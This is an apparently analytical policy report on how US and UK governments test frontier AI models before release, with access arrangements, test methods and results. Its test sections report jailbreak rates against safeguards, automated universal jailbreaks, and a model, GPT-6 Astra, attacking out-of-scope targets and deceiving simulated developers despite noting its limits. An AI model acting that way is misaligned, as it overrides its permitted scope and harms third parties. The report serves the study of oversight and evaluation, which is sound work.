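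If testers find a jailbreak on day 20 and the developer retrains the model to block it, the government has at most ten days to test the new version before partners receive it on day 30. Retraining may also have changed the model's behaviour in other ways. No public rule settles whether the developer should submit the new version or whether the 30 days start again.

On day 30 the developer may have heard nothing from the officials. It can still release the model, but it has no document stating that they have finished or that they found nothing serious. The unpublished framework might provide for such a document, in which case participating companies know something important that their customers and investors do not.

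### How trusted partners get access

The list of withheld records is the best public evidence of how the government handles early access in practice. Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, that identify trusted partners cleared to access a covered model before its release. The messages date from June 25 to September 17. The government withheld them because it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

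This suggests that a developer sends the National Cyber Director's office a list of customers, and officials reply with the ones that may have the model early. The order describes collaborating to select partners, but a company that waits for an email clearing its customers is in practice asking for permission, at least for that stage of the launch. The company may still be free to ignore the reply, but the messages that might clarify this are secret.

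The dates also show that officials were clearing partners more than a month before they finished the seven-page framework. Either the NSA had already designated a model under a process that was not due until August, or the officials who compiled the list in October applied the term "covered model" to earlier cases.

Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them. The records support only the claim about customers, and only for early access. None of the descriptions mentions a decision to allow or refuse a company's general release.

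### The launches since June

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was an early test of the new approach. OpenAI first offered the model as a limited preview, then released it on July 9, three weeks before officials completed the framework. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI ahead of the release, but doesn't say whether officials asked for the preview or influenced the date. The earliest message about trusted partners came two weeks before the release, so it may concern GPT-5.6, but it could equally concern Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the government had taken off the market with export controls in June. There is therefore good evidence that the government was involved in the GPT-5.6 launch, but not that it asked OpenAI to delay it.

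On July 21, Google said it had given the government access to a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it. This looks like the company's own choice, and Google had commercial reasons to make it, since federal agencies are natural customers for a cybersecurity model.

GPT-6 Astra followed in early September, about five weeks after the framework was complete, which left just enough time for a full 30-day review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra for government review and called the process productive, according to CBS News. He described the submission as OpenAI's own act, but officials may have requested it beforehand. Altman also had a product to launch and good relations with the government to maintain, and "productive" could describe a review that led to many fixes or none.

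OpenAI also released Astra in stages, starting with a limited group. Government pressure is one possible reason, but a developer might also choose to stage a launch to give defenders a head start or because it lacks the computing power to serve everyone at once. CBS News noted that companies do not have to disclose a review's results or even that they took part, so customers often cannot tell why a launch was staged.

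The launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the government's influence most clearly. Anthropic made the model available only to a set of American organisations. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, on enikos.gr, quotes Anthropic's announcement in Greek. In it, the company said that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, which suggests that Anthropic did not control the schedule alone.

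Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to let American officials test new models before Britain did. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". So the government asked for a limit on foreign access, and Anthropic appears to have complied. It is less clear whether the government also asked Anthropic to limit access within the United States, though the company's wording about domestic partners suggests it did.

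Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which also went to a limited group first, is the hardest of these launches to classify. The AI minister confirmed that British testers had the model in October. This is consistent with American officials having already finished their review, but also with Google never having held the model back for them, since the request Politico reported went to OpenAI and Anthropic. British access therefore does not show whether Google itself chose to limit the release.

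### Two readings of "voluntary"

When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it created a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced cyber models, and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." PBS also quotes the White House as saying that oversight on that scale would chill free speech and innovation. The order's text supports the claim that participation is voluntary, since it contains no penalty for a developer that stays out and explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement.

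Lawyers and analysts have been more cautious. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form", and the title of its client alert described a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. The firm was referring to the classified benchmarks at the NSA and the government-managed review window that the order creates. Skadden thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Once agencies have the staff and tests and are used to seeing models early, Congress or a later president could make the review compulsory with few changes.

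Others point to what a company might lose by refusing. TechTarget doubted that the review would remain voluntary in practice for vendors that work with federal agencies or bid for government contracts. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime".

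Thierer's phrase overstates the public evidence. Under a licensing regime, it would be illegal for a developer to launch without permission, but it is legal here. Critics also struggle to name a company that officials punished for declining a review. Allen cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of retaliation, but that dispute was about the military use of Anthropic's models.

But the administration's reading leaves out the powers that officials hold under other laws. Every developer at the August meeting knew that the government had taken two Anthropic models off the market in June without needing the framework. A developer deciding whether to submit its next model will remember this, even if no official mentions it. Axios has described the administration's approach as an "ad hoc system" of interventions aimed at particular companies, with few published standards. Under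 such a system, a company cannot easily predict the consequences of refusing, and it may cooperate simply because the consequence of cooperating, a month's delay, is known.

Officials could use the same powers against a developer that has cooperated fully, so the pressure to take part does not mean that taking part protects it any better.

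## Arrangements with the UK institute and international commitments

Most of the models UK AISI tests belong to foreign companies, and no law requires those companies to supply them. Its access depends on pledges made at two summits, memoranda with individual developers, and working relationships that no public document fully describes.

### The Bletchley pledges

In June 2023, five months before the institute existed, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told a technology conference in London that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Early access suggests that officials see a model before customers do, while priority access could mean only that they are among the first to get it once it is on sale. Because Sunak announced the commitment himself, the companies never had to say which they meant.

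Sunak's government then hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Before the summit, it "encouraged" developers to publish their safety policies, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes the underlying commitments as voluntary. On the second day, several governments and leading developers backed a plan to test new models before and after release, and Sunak announced that they would "work together" on it.

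The official record of that plan is a chair's statement, the host's summary of what the participants agreed. The plan set no minimum for the length or type of access testers get, so a company has worked together with them whether it gives them two days or two months and a version of the model without safeguards.

### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea hosted a second summit in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The commitments are more demanding than anything agreed at Bletchley. Signatories commit to assessing a model's risks before deploying it and to setting thresholds above which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. They also commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds.

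The wording is much weaker on outside testing. Companies "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent third parties, the companies' "home governments" and other bodies those governments consider appropriate. The home government of OpenAI and Anthropic is the American one. Read literally, the commitments, which Britain helped to write, let the British institute test American models as an independent third party or as a body the American government considers appropriate. This made little practical difference in 2024, when the American and British institutes were testing models together. Google DeepMind's home government is less clear, because the company has its headquarters in London and an American parent.

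Signatories also promise to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks, so a company can keep this promise by reporting that no government took part.

Each company also sets its own thresholds. Society for Computers & Law reports that developers told MPs at the Commons committee's 2026 hearings that they would not release unsafe models, but that they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. One signatory can therefore release a model that another would have held back, without either breaking its commitments.

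### Memoranda with individual developers

The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. It published the texts, so outsiders can read more of them than of the American agreements, but they are mostly about subjects other than safety. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, which sets conditions on the former prime minister's job with the company, describes Anthropic's memorandum as "on AI opportunities" and cites the company's announcement about using AI to transform public services. OpenAI's memorandum is also largely about public services and infrastructure, although it provides for sharing technical information with UK AISI.

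Google DeepMind comes closest to promising access, because it also has a memorandum with the institute itself, under which it shares proprietary models for joint safety research. This does not commit it to handing over every new model before launch. Researchers can usefully study how to monitor a model's reasoning, for example, with a model that has been on sale for months.

In practice the institute gets more access than these documents promise. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes voluntary work that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025, in which the British and American institutes evaluated the companies' safeguards and helped to strengthen them. A month earlier, UK AISI had written that developers gave it deep access to their systems. When the institute tested agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6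 Sol in July 2026, it switched off the companies' cyber classifiers, which block requests for help with hacking, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The companies could withdraw this access without breaking any public commitment.

The two sides also have dealings unrelated to testing. The government's autumn 2026 budget gave the institute another £120 million, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* reports that a new national biosecurity programme will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. The government is thus accepting help from two companies whose models it tests, which gives British officials another reason to stay on good terms with them. Nothing suggests that this has softened any finding.

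### Who gave access in 2024 and 2025

Politico reported in April 2024, about six months into the Bletchley plan, that most leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, and that Google DeepMind was the main exception. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

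Neither man claimed that his company had given the access. Clark raised a practical problem, which was that developers often finish a model shortly before launching it, and in early 2024 nobody had settled how to give outsiders secure access in the meantime. Clegg objected to the principle of testing by several governments, so better procedures would not have resolved his objection.

The institute's publications fit this account. In May 2024 it released its first technical results, from tests it ran in April on "publicly available" models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. This is weak evidence of a lack of access, since the institute could have tested unreleased models and kept the results private. But the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was worried enough to ask the next government to identify any developer that had refused access.

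The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, published the same month, argued that UK AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems are safe, and that fixing this would take statutory powers and evaluations designed with sector regulators. On this view, more access alone would not be enough. A model that behaves well in a laboratory may still give bad advice in a hospital, and UK AISI does not test the system the hospital uses.

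Access improved later that year. In November and December the British and American institutes published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, both of which they had examined before release. By July 8, 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core models before deployment from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reports. His statement does not cover Meta, Microsoft or xAI, which all signed at Seoul. A company could also decide that a smaller or more specialised model is not "core".

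The release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over whether the company had kept its promises. Google released the model to the public in March 2025, labeled "experimental", and published the first safety document for it about three weeks later. In an open letter in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Critics complained that the safety information came late and lacked detail, and that UK AISI had apparently received the model only after the public had.

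Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". Google did not specify in its reply whether UK AISI tested the model before release.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google had explained in the spring that it would publish full documentation once the model left its experimental phase. If the release is the end of that phase, a test in April came before it. But anyone could use the model in March, including people whom the safeguards are supposed to stop, so the critics' definition fits the purpose of testing better. The Seoul text does not define "deploying" a model, which in effect leaves the choice of definition to the developer.

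### The American request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without first giving it to UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, writes that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing a model before release. Kelly cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to submit the model although it had given similar American organisations access. The model has relaxed safeguards and is available only to approved partners in the company's cyber defence programme, so its abilities are the kind a foreign government would most want to know about in advance.

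On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Before that report, the omission had looked for three weeks like Anthropic's decision. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also handles the lists of trusted partners that may use a covered model early. The office seems to have made an allied government's testers wait for American officials, much as it does with outside parties such as banks and power companies.

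It is fairly well established that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. None of the parties denied it. Politico got no comment from Anthropic, Bloomberg got none from OpenAI, and neither outlet heard back from the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

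The British government said in a statement that UK AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and with leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The statement did not address the request. The timing was awkward for the government because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had been at the United Nations that same week, promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

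It is less certain that the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the American move led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing the model. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. The company never gave a reason, though its announcement said it was coordinating with the US government on wider access. The request is the most likely explanation, but Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as wanting to limit the number of places where a model with relaxed safeguards is running.

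UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint. His account complicates the American official's claim that reviewing models first was the policy for "every new frontier model". Astra launched in the same week as Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American officials had finished reviewing Astra in time for UK AISI to test it, or perhaps the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested. Either way, two American developers with similar relationships with UK AISI gave it different access within days of each other.

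De Zoete also wrote in his letter that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". The phrase implies that the institute tests only some models and can learn from them what the newest models are capable of. That is reasonable for a government that wants to know what attackers may soon be able to do. It does not help a customer of an untested model, because two models with similar abilities can have very different safeguards.

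### The reversal

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. LBC, citing the Telegraph, credits lobbying by Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters report that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Most of the coverage therefore relies on the Telegraph, but Narayan's statement soon afterwards that the institute was testing the latest models makes the report credible.

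Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access was restored after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the reported reversal. Once the request ended, Anthropic was free to hand the model over but was not obliged to.

Reuters described the change as letting developers share models with Britain "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. That wording is odd for the end of a mere request, and it suggests that the companies had not felt free to ignore it. They had reason for caution, because in June the US government had used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering two models to any foreign national. A rule that broad would presumably cover UK AISI staff.

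The White House has published neither the request nor its withdrawal, so a developer cannot look up whether it may give its next model to British testers first. It would be wise to ask the National Cyber Director's office, though the answer could change again, as it did twice in the autumn of 2026.

### Cooperation between institutes

The American and British governments signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. They agreed to develop tests together, share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint exercise on a "publicly accessible" model. The exercise was easy to promise because neither government needed a developer's permission to test such a model. The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 went further than the memorandum required and depended on the companies' consent.

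Britain has made narrower arrangements with other countries. The UK institute announced a partnership with its Canadian counterpart in 2024, and in May 2026 it listed an agreement with Australia's institute to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Those findings need not include confidential test results for an unreleased model, which a developer may have supplied on condition that they stay with the UK institute.

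An international network of safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as its first members. Its first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights were already public. This was a sensible choice for institutes that wanted to learn why two laboratories get different scores from the same model. But membership does not entitle an institute to test a model that a developer has shared only with another member.

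The institutes also share software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes, and evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, the British institute's open-source testing framework. This makes results easier to compare and repeat, but two institutes may also miss the same problems. If both run the same set of hacking tasks on the same version of a model and find nothing alarming, the second result adds less evidence than it would if each had designed its own tasks.

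### Whether one institute's tests can replace another's

Developers would save time if one government accepted another's tests, so Clegg's complaint about jumping through hoops has some merit. A company that allows six governments two weeks each to test a model, one after the other, delays its launch by twelve weeks. It also gives six groups of people access to a model it needs to keep secret.

A technical finding can often serve both governments. If British testers discover a universal jailbreak and the developer fixes it, American customers are safer too, and American testers can look for other problems. The developer can use the finding whichever institute made it, provided both had the same version of the model.

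One country cannot accept another's approval of an AI model, because the institutes do not issue approvals. Countries can accept one another's certificates for aircraft or electrical goods because each certificate refers to a standard that the other country knows. AI testing has no shared pass mark, so an American official who receives a British report learns what the testers found but still has to decide how to interpret it. The June order does not mention foreign tests, so the NSA's director can designate a model as covered regardless of what UK AISI has concluded.

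The governments also test for national reasons that another country's work cannot satisfy. The American official who explained the September request said that Washington wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Even a thorough British test would not patch American servers. Likewise, if UK AISI had only an American summary of what Mythos 5.1 can do, it would know only what American officials chose to share, and they might leave out the parts most useful for protecting British hospitals.

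A developer that has satisfied one institute should therefore expect the other to begin its own evaluation from scratch and perhaps ask better questions. It should also expect the order of testing to matter politically, even where it makes no technical difference.

### The institute's legal position

UK AISI has no statutory powers, and its involvement in a test doesn't bind the British bodies that do have them. Professional Security's *MPs on AI* describes one of them, the communications regulator Ofcom, as having "a broad new suite of powers" under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom can investigate a chatbot service covered by the act whether or not UK AISI has tested the model behind it.

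Successive governments have come close to changing this. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants UK AISI to become a regulator, notes that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said Labour would make the companies' commitments mandatory, but that they remained voluntary. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but opposes making UK AISI a regulator, because enforcement would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. This is a real drawback, since a company's engineers will probably talk less freely to a regulator that can fine them.

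The AI plans that the government set out on September 7, 2026 included no frontier AI bill. In November, the Commons committee called for one to be introduced in the next parliamentary session. The prime minister responded to the growing risks at the end of that month but announced no legal duty. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and was "offering" them the institute's expertise for independent evaluation. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

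A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give the institute far more leverage than goodwill does. But such a law would not have settled the dispute of September 2026. If the British government required Anthropic to hand over a model that the US government wanted to keep in the United States, the company would have to defy one of them or stay out of the British market, and it is based in the United States, whose government has already taken its models offline.

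## What institutes tested before release and what they found

Access is only useful to a developer if the institutes test the model well. The two most detailed public accounts of pre-release testing are the joint American and British reports of late 2024 on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models are now far behind the frontier, but the reports are still a good guide to how such testing works.

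### The steps of a test

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that the developer gave them access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a limited period" before its release, but they did not say how many days. The institutes ran separate tests and discussed methods and results with each other.

Staff then choose the tasks, which for Sonnet covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The hacking tasks were mostly "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI used 47 cybersecurity challenges, 15 public and 32 private. Other researchers can repeat a test built on public tasks, but the model may have seen the answers in training. Private tasks avoid that problem, but outsiders have to trust the institute's word on how hard they are. For biology, the US institute chose questions about practical laboratory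 work because models already did about as well as experts on many tests of textbook knowledge.

Testers next try to draw out everything the model can do, a step they call elicitation. A model that only produces text cannot hack anything, so the testers build an agent around it. Their software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, runs the command the model outputs in an isolated environment, and sends back the result. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps.

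Small faults in this software can make a capable model look harmless, so staff tried the agent on practice tasks, read the results by hand, and adjusted the prompts and environments before the full test. According to the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), some faults remained after the full run, so staff made more repairs and ran everything again.

Testers also give the model several attempts at each task, since an attacker can keep trying. The institutes measure this with Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt would probably fail if tested once, but it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts.

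Testers probe the safeguards by sending harmful requests, both plainly and with attacks designed to get around refusals. Another AI model grades the answers, and people check a sample of the grades. Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and a model that agrees to help but gives bad advice is less dangerous. UK AISI therefore tried one of its attacks on harmless science questions as well. The attack barely lowered Sonnet's accuracy, from 60.6% to 60.1%.

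The institutes compared each new model with others already on sale. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, a release probably adds less risk. The Sonnet testers tuned their agents mainly for Claude models to avoid missing a dangerous improvement. This may have exaggerated Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models, and the institutes warned readers not to use the comparison to choose a product.

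Anthropic and OpenAI received the testers' findings before release, but the public did not see them until 28 days after the Sonnet launch and 13 days after the o1 launch. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the institutes' tests but not their results.

### The 2024 results

The institutes summarised their findings in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The table lists the main capability scores, each next to the best score among the comparison models.

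| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US AI development tasks | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

o1 has two entries because the summary gives 36% and the technical report gives 46%. o1 would be well behind the best comparison model at 36% but level with it at 46%. The institutes updated the summary in February 2025, but the discrepancy remains.

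Many of the other gaps are small for tests of this size. The US cyber test had 40 challenges, so o1's ten-point lead is four challenges. The standard error of its score is about eight points. The lead is probably real, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did. But a gap of two or three points is weak evidence of a difference between models.

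The AI development scores are another reason for caution. Upgraded Sonnet scored 57% in November. A month later it was among the comparison models for o1, and the best comparison score was 49%. If the US institute included Sonnet in that part of the test, its score fell by at least eight points because of changes in the agent or the tasks, or by chance.

In biology, Sonnet scored well below human experts on most of the US institute's questions. When it had software tools for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings on both models from the public. A public report may therefore omit a problem that the developer knows about but its customers cannot read about.

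The worst results concerned Sonnet's safeguards. UK AISI reused an attack it had built for the previous version. The new version complied with one set of harmful requests 78% of the time on the first attempt, and with 98% of them at least once in five attempts. A simple attack on agents built with Sonnet raised compliance from 13% to 84%. The US institute also got around the safeguards in most cases with public jailbreaks. UK AISI judged that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and both institutes noted that other companies' models were similarly vulnerable.

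Anthropic released the model anyway. The institutes neither called the release a mistake nor endorsed it. Both reports include a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". A model can therefore fail a large part of a government test and still reach customers without any official objection.

The o1 test did not cover safeguards. OpenAI had supplied an early version that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release and had trouble using tools. The institutes worked around the tool problems, but warned that a better version might score higher. Neither summary mentions any change the developer made because of the tests.

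### Repairing safeguards in 2025

In 2025 the institutes' work on safeguards became more of an ongoing exchange with developers. In September, UK AISI described its voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security. This work led both companies to strengthen their safeguards.

Repeated testing is a better way to check safeguards than a single test shortly before launch. If testers find a jailbreak in March and the developer blocks it in April, the testers can check in May whether a variation still works. The developer can then be confident that it has fixed the jailbreaks the testers found, though others may remain.

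In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer whose safeguards had withstood human testers in 2025 could not assume they would withstand this technique a few months later, even if the model had not changed.

The institute also began running tests relevant to loss of control inside AI companies. In November 2025 it published alignment evaluations, which test whether a model would act against its operators, of several Claude models, including a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. By July 2026 it was also running test attacks on the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models.

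### The hacking tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete challenges of that difficulty before April 2025.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many computers, so UK AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

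UK AISI did not say whether it began these tests before the April announcement. It probably did, given what the AI minister told Parliament in July about access to Anthropic's models. Either way, Anthropic had said the model was too powerful for general release, so access was still restricted when the results came out.

The institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, relays that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had solved Cooling Tower before. The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. Anthropic sold both versions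 under one name, so a bank that read the April results in June might have underestimated the model it was using.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to solve one of the simulations from start to finish, and UK AISI called it one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. The institute said both models did much better than its earlier trends predicted. In November 2025 it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. It was unsure whether the two new results marked an even faster trend.

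The institutes also evaluate open-weight models. In July 2026 they jointly found that China's Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. UK AISI separately estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, a developer's safeguards and staged releases mostly give defenders a few months before attackers can get similar help from a model without working safeguards.

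### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it began releasing the model. The card includes several results from UK AISI's pre-release tests.

One UK AISI test of Astra followed recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. It concerned supply-chain attacks, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. UK AISI gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation. In the scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach anything real.

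In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets that were not part of the challenge. For example, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and created fake identities to deceive the project's developers. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often seemed to know that it might be exceeding what the task allowed. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, its written reasoning always discussed those limits, and it often went ahead anyway. It frequently asked the user for permission, but sometimes continued after receiving only automated messages.

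UK AISI published its own account 25 days after the launch, on September 28. It found that Astra did this more often than OpenAI's previous models. The Next Web reported a rate of 29.2% for a pre-release version without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card's rate of 12% presumably comes from different runs or a different way of counting.

OpenAI could use the finding from this test, since an operator can reduce the behaviour with a sentence in the instructions. The company's account of the test does not mention changing the model in response. OpenAI had strengthened its own protections before the release, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools, but it links that work to its own experience and the Hugging Face incident.

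In another set of simulations, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without being told to. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so UK AISI also examined whether people could follow Astra's reasoning. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol managed problems that take under four minutes. Astra also followed instructions about how to word its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for its predecessor.

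These abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but UK AISI did not test whether Astra does so. The institute ran out of time for the tests that would have come closest, in which the model acts as an agent.

### A calculation: what a clean test shows

The institutes found something in all of these tests. A developer is more likely to misread a test in which they find nothing, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much a developer can learn from such a test.

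Suppose eight testers spend three weeks, about 1,000 hours in total, trying to break a model's safeguards and find no failure. If failures are discovered independently of each other at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e^(−rT).

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 hours of testing would find no failures only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−1000r) equal to 0.05 gives *r* of about 0.003, or three failures per 1,000 hours. The testers can reasonably rule out rates higher than that, but not a rate such as one per 1,000 hours, because a model with that rate would still pass more than a third of the time.

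After release, far more people will try. The table compares the 1,000-hour test with 100,000 hours of attempts by outsiders, the total if 10,000 people each spent ten hours.

| True rate of discovery | Chance of a clean 1,000-hour test | Chance of a find in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | Under 0.01% | Almost 100% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | Over 99.99% |
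| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% | 63% |

A safeguard with one discoverable failure per 10,000 hours would pass the test about 90% of the time. In their 100,000 hours, outsiders would find about ten failures on average, and the chance of their finding none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The institute could therefore make no mistakes and find no failures, yet outsiders could still find a jailbreak soon after launch.

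The clean test is still useful because it practically rules out a failure that testers would find once every 100 hours, and many models have had failures that were much easier to find. For example, the attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked with little or no modification.

The calculation also assumes that outsiders find failures at the same hourly rate as testers, that the released model is the one the testers tested, and that testers recognise the failures they see. Some outsiders will be less skilled, but even if they find failures at a tenth of the testers' rate, the third model in the table still has a 63% chance of failing in public. Outsiders can also share methods and build on one another's work, so their rate of discovery may rise over time.

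More testing lowers the bound slowly. To rule out rates above one per 10,000 hours with the same confidence, the institute would need about 30,000 clean hours, or nearly two years of work by the same eight people. Automated attacks are much faster, but testers may learn less from a thousand hours of similar attacks than from a hundred hours of varied ones, because similar attempts aren't independent.

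### Too little time, and a version that changes

Testers rarely get as much time as they want. UK AISI wrote that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis in its monitoring tests on Astra. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research, a private organisation, had three days to test Astra and could see the model's reasoning for two of them.

Computing power also limits what these tests can show. UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, in each attempt on its simulated networks. The model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than the test suggests. The institute later reported that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to advance.

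To cope with the shortage of time, the institutes planned in 2024 to continue with longer evaluations after release. UK AISI has also released a tool that stops a test early once its result is precise and uses the saved computing power to refine results that are still uncertain. Both help, but a test that finishes after a model's release can't inform the decision to release it.

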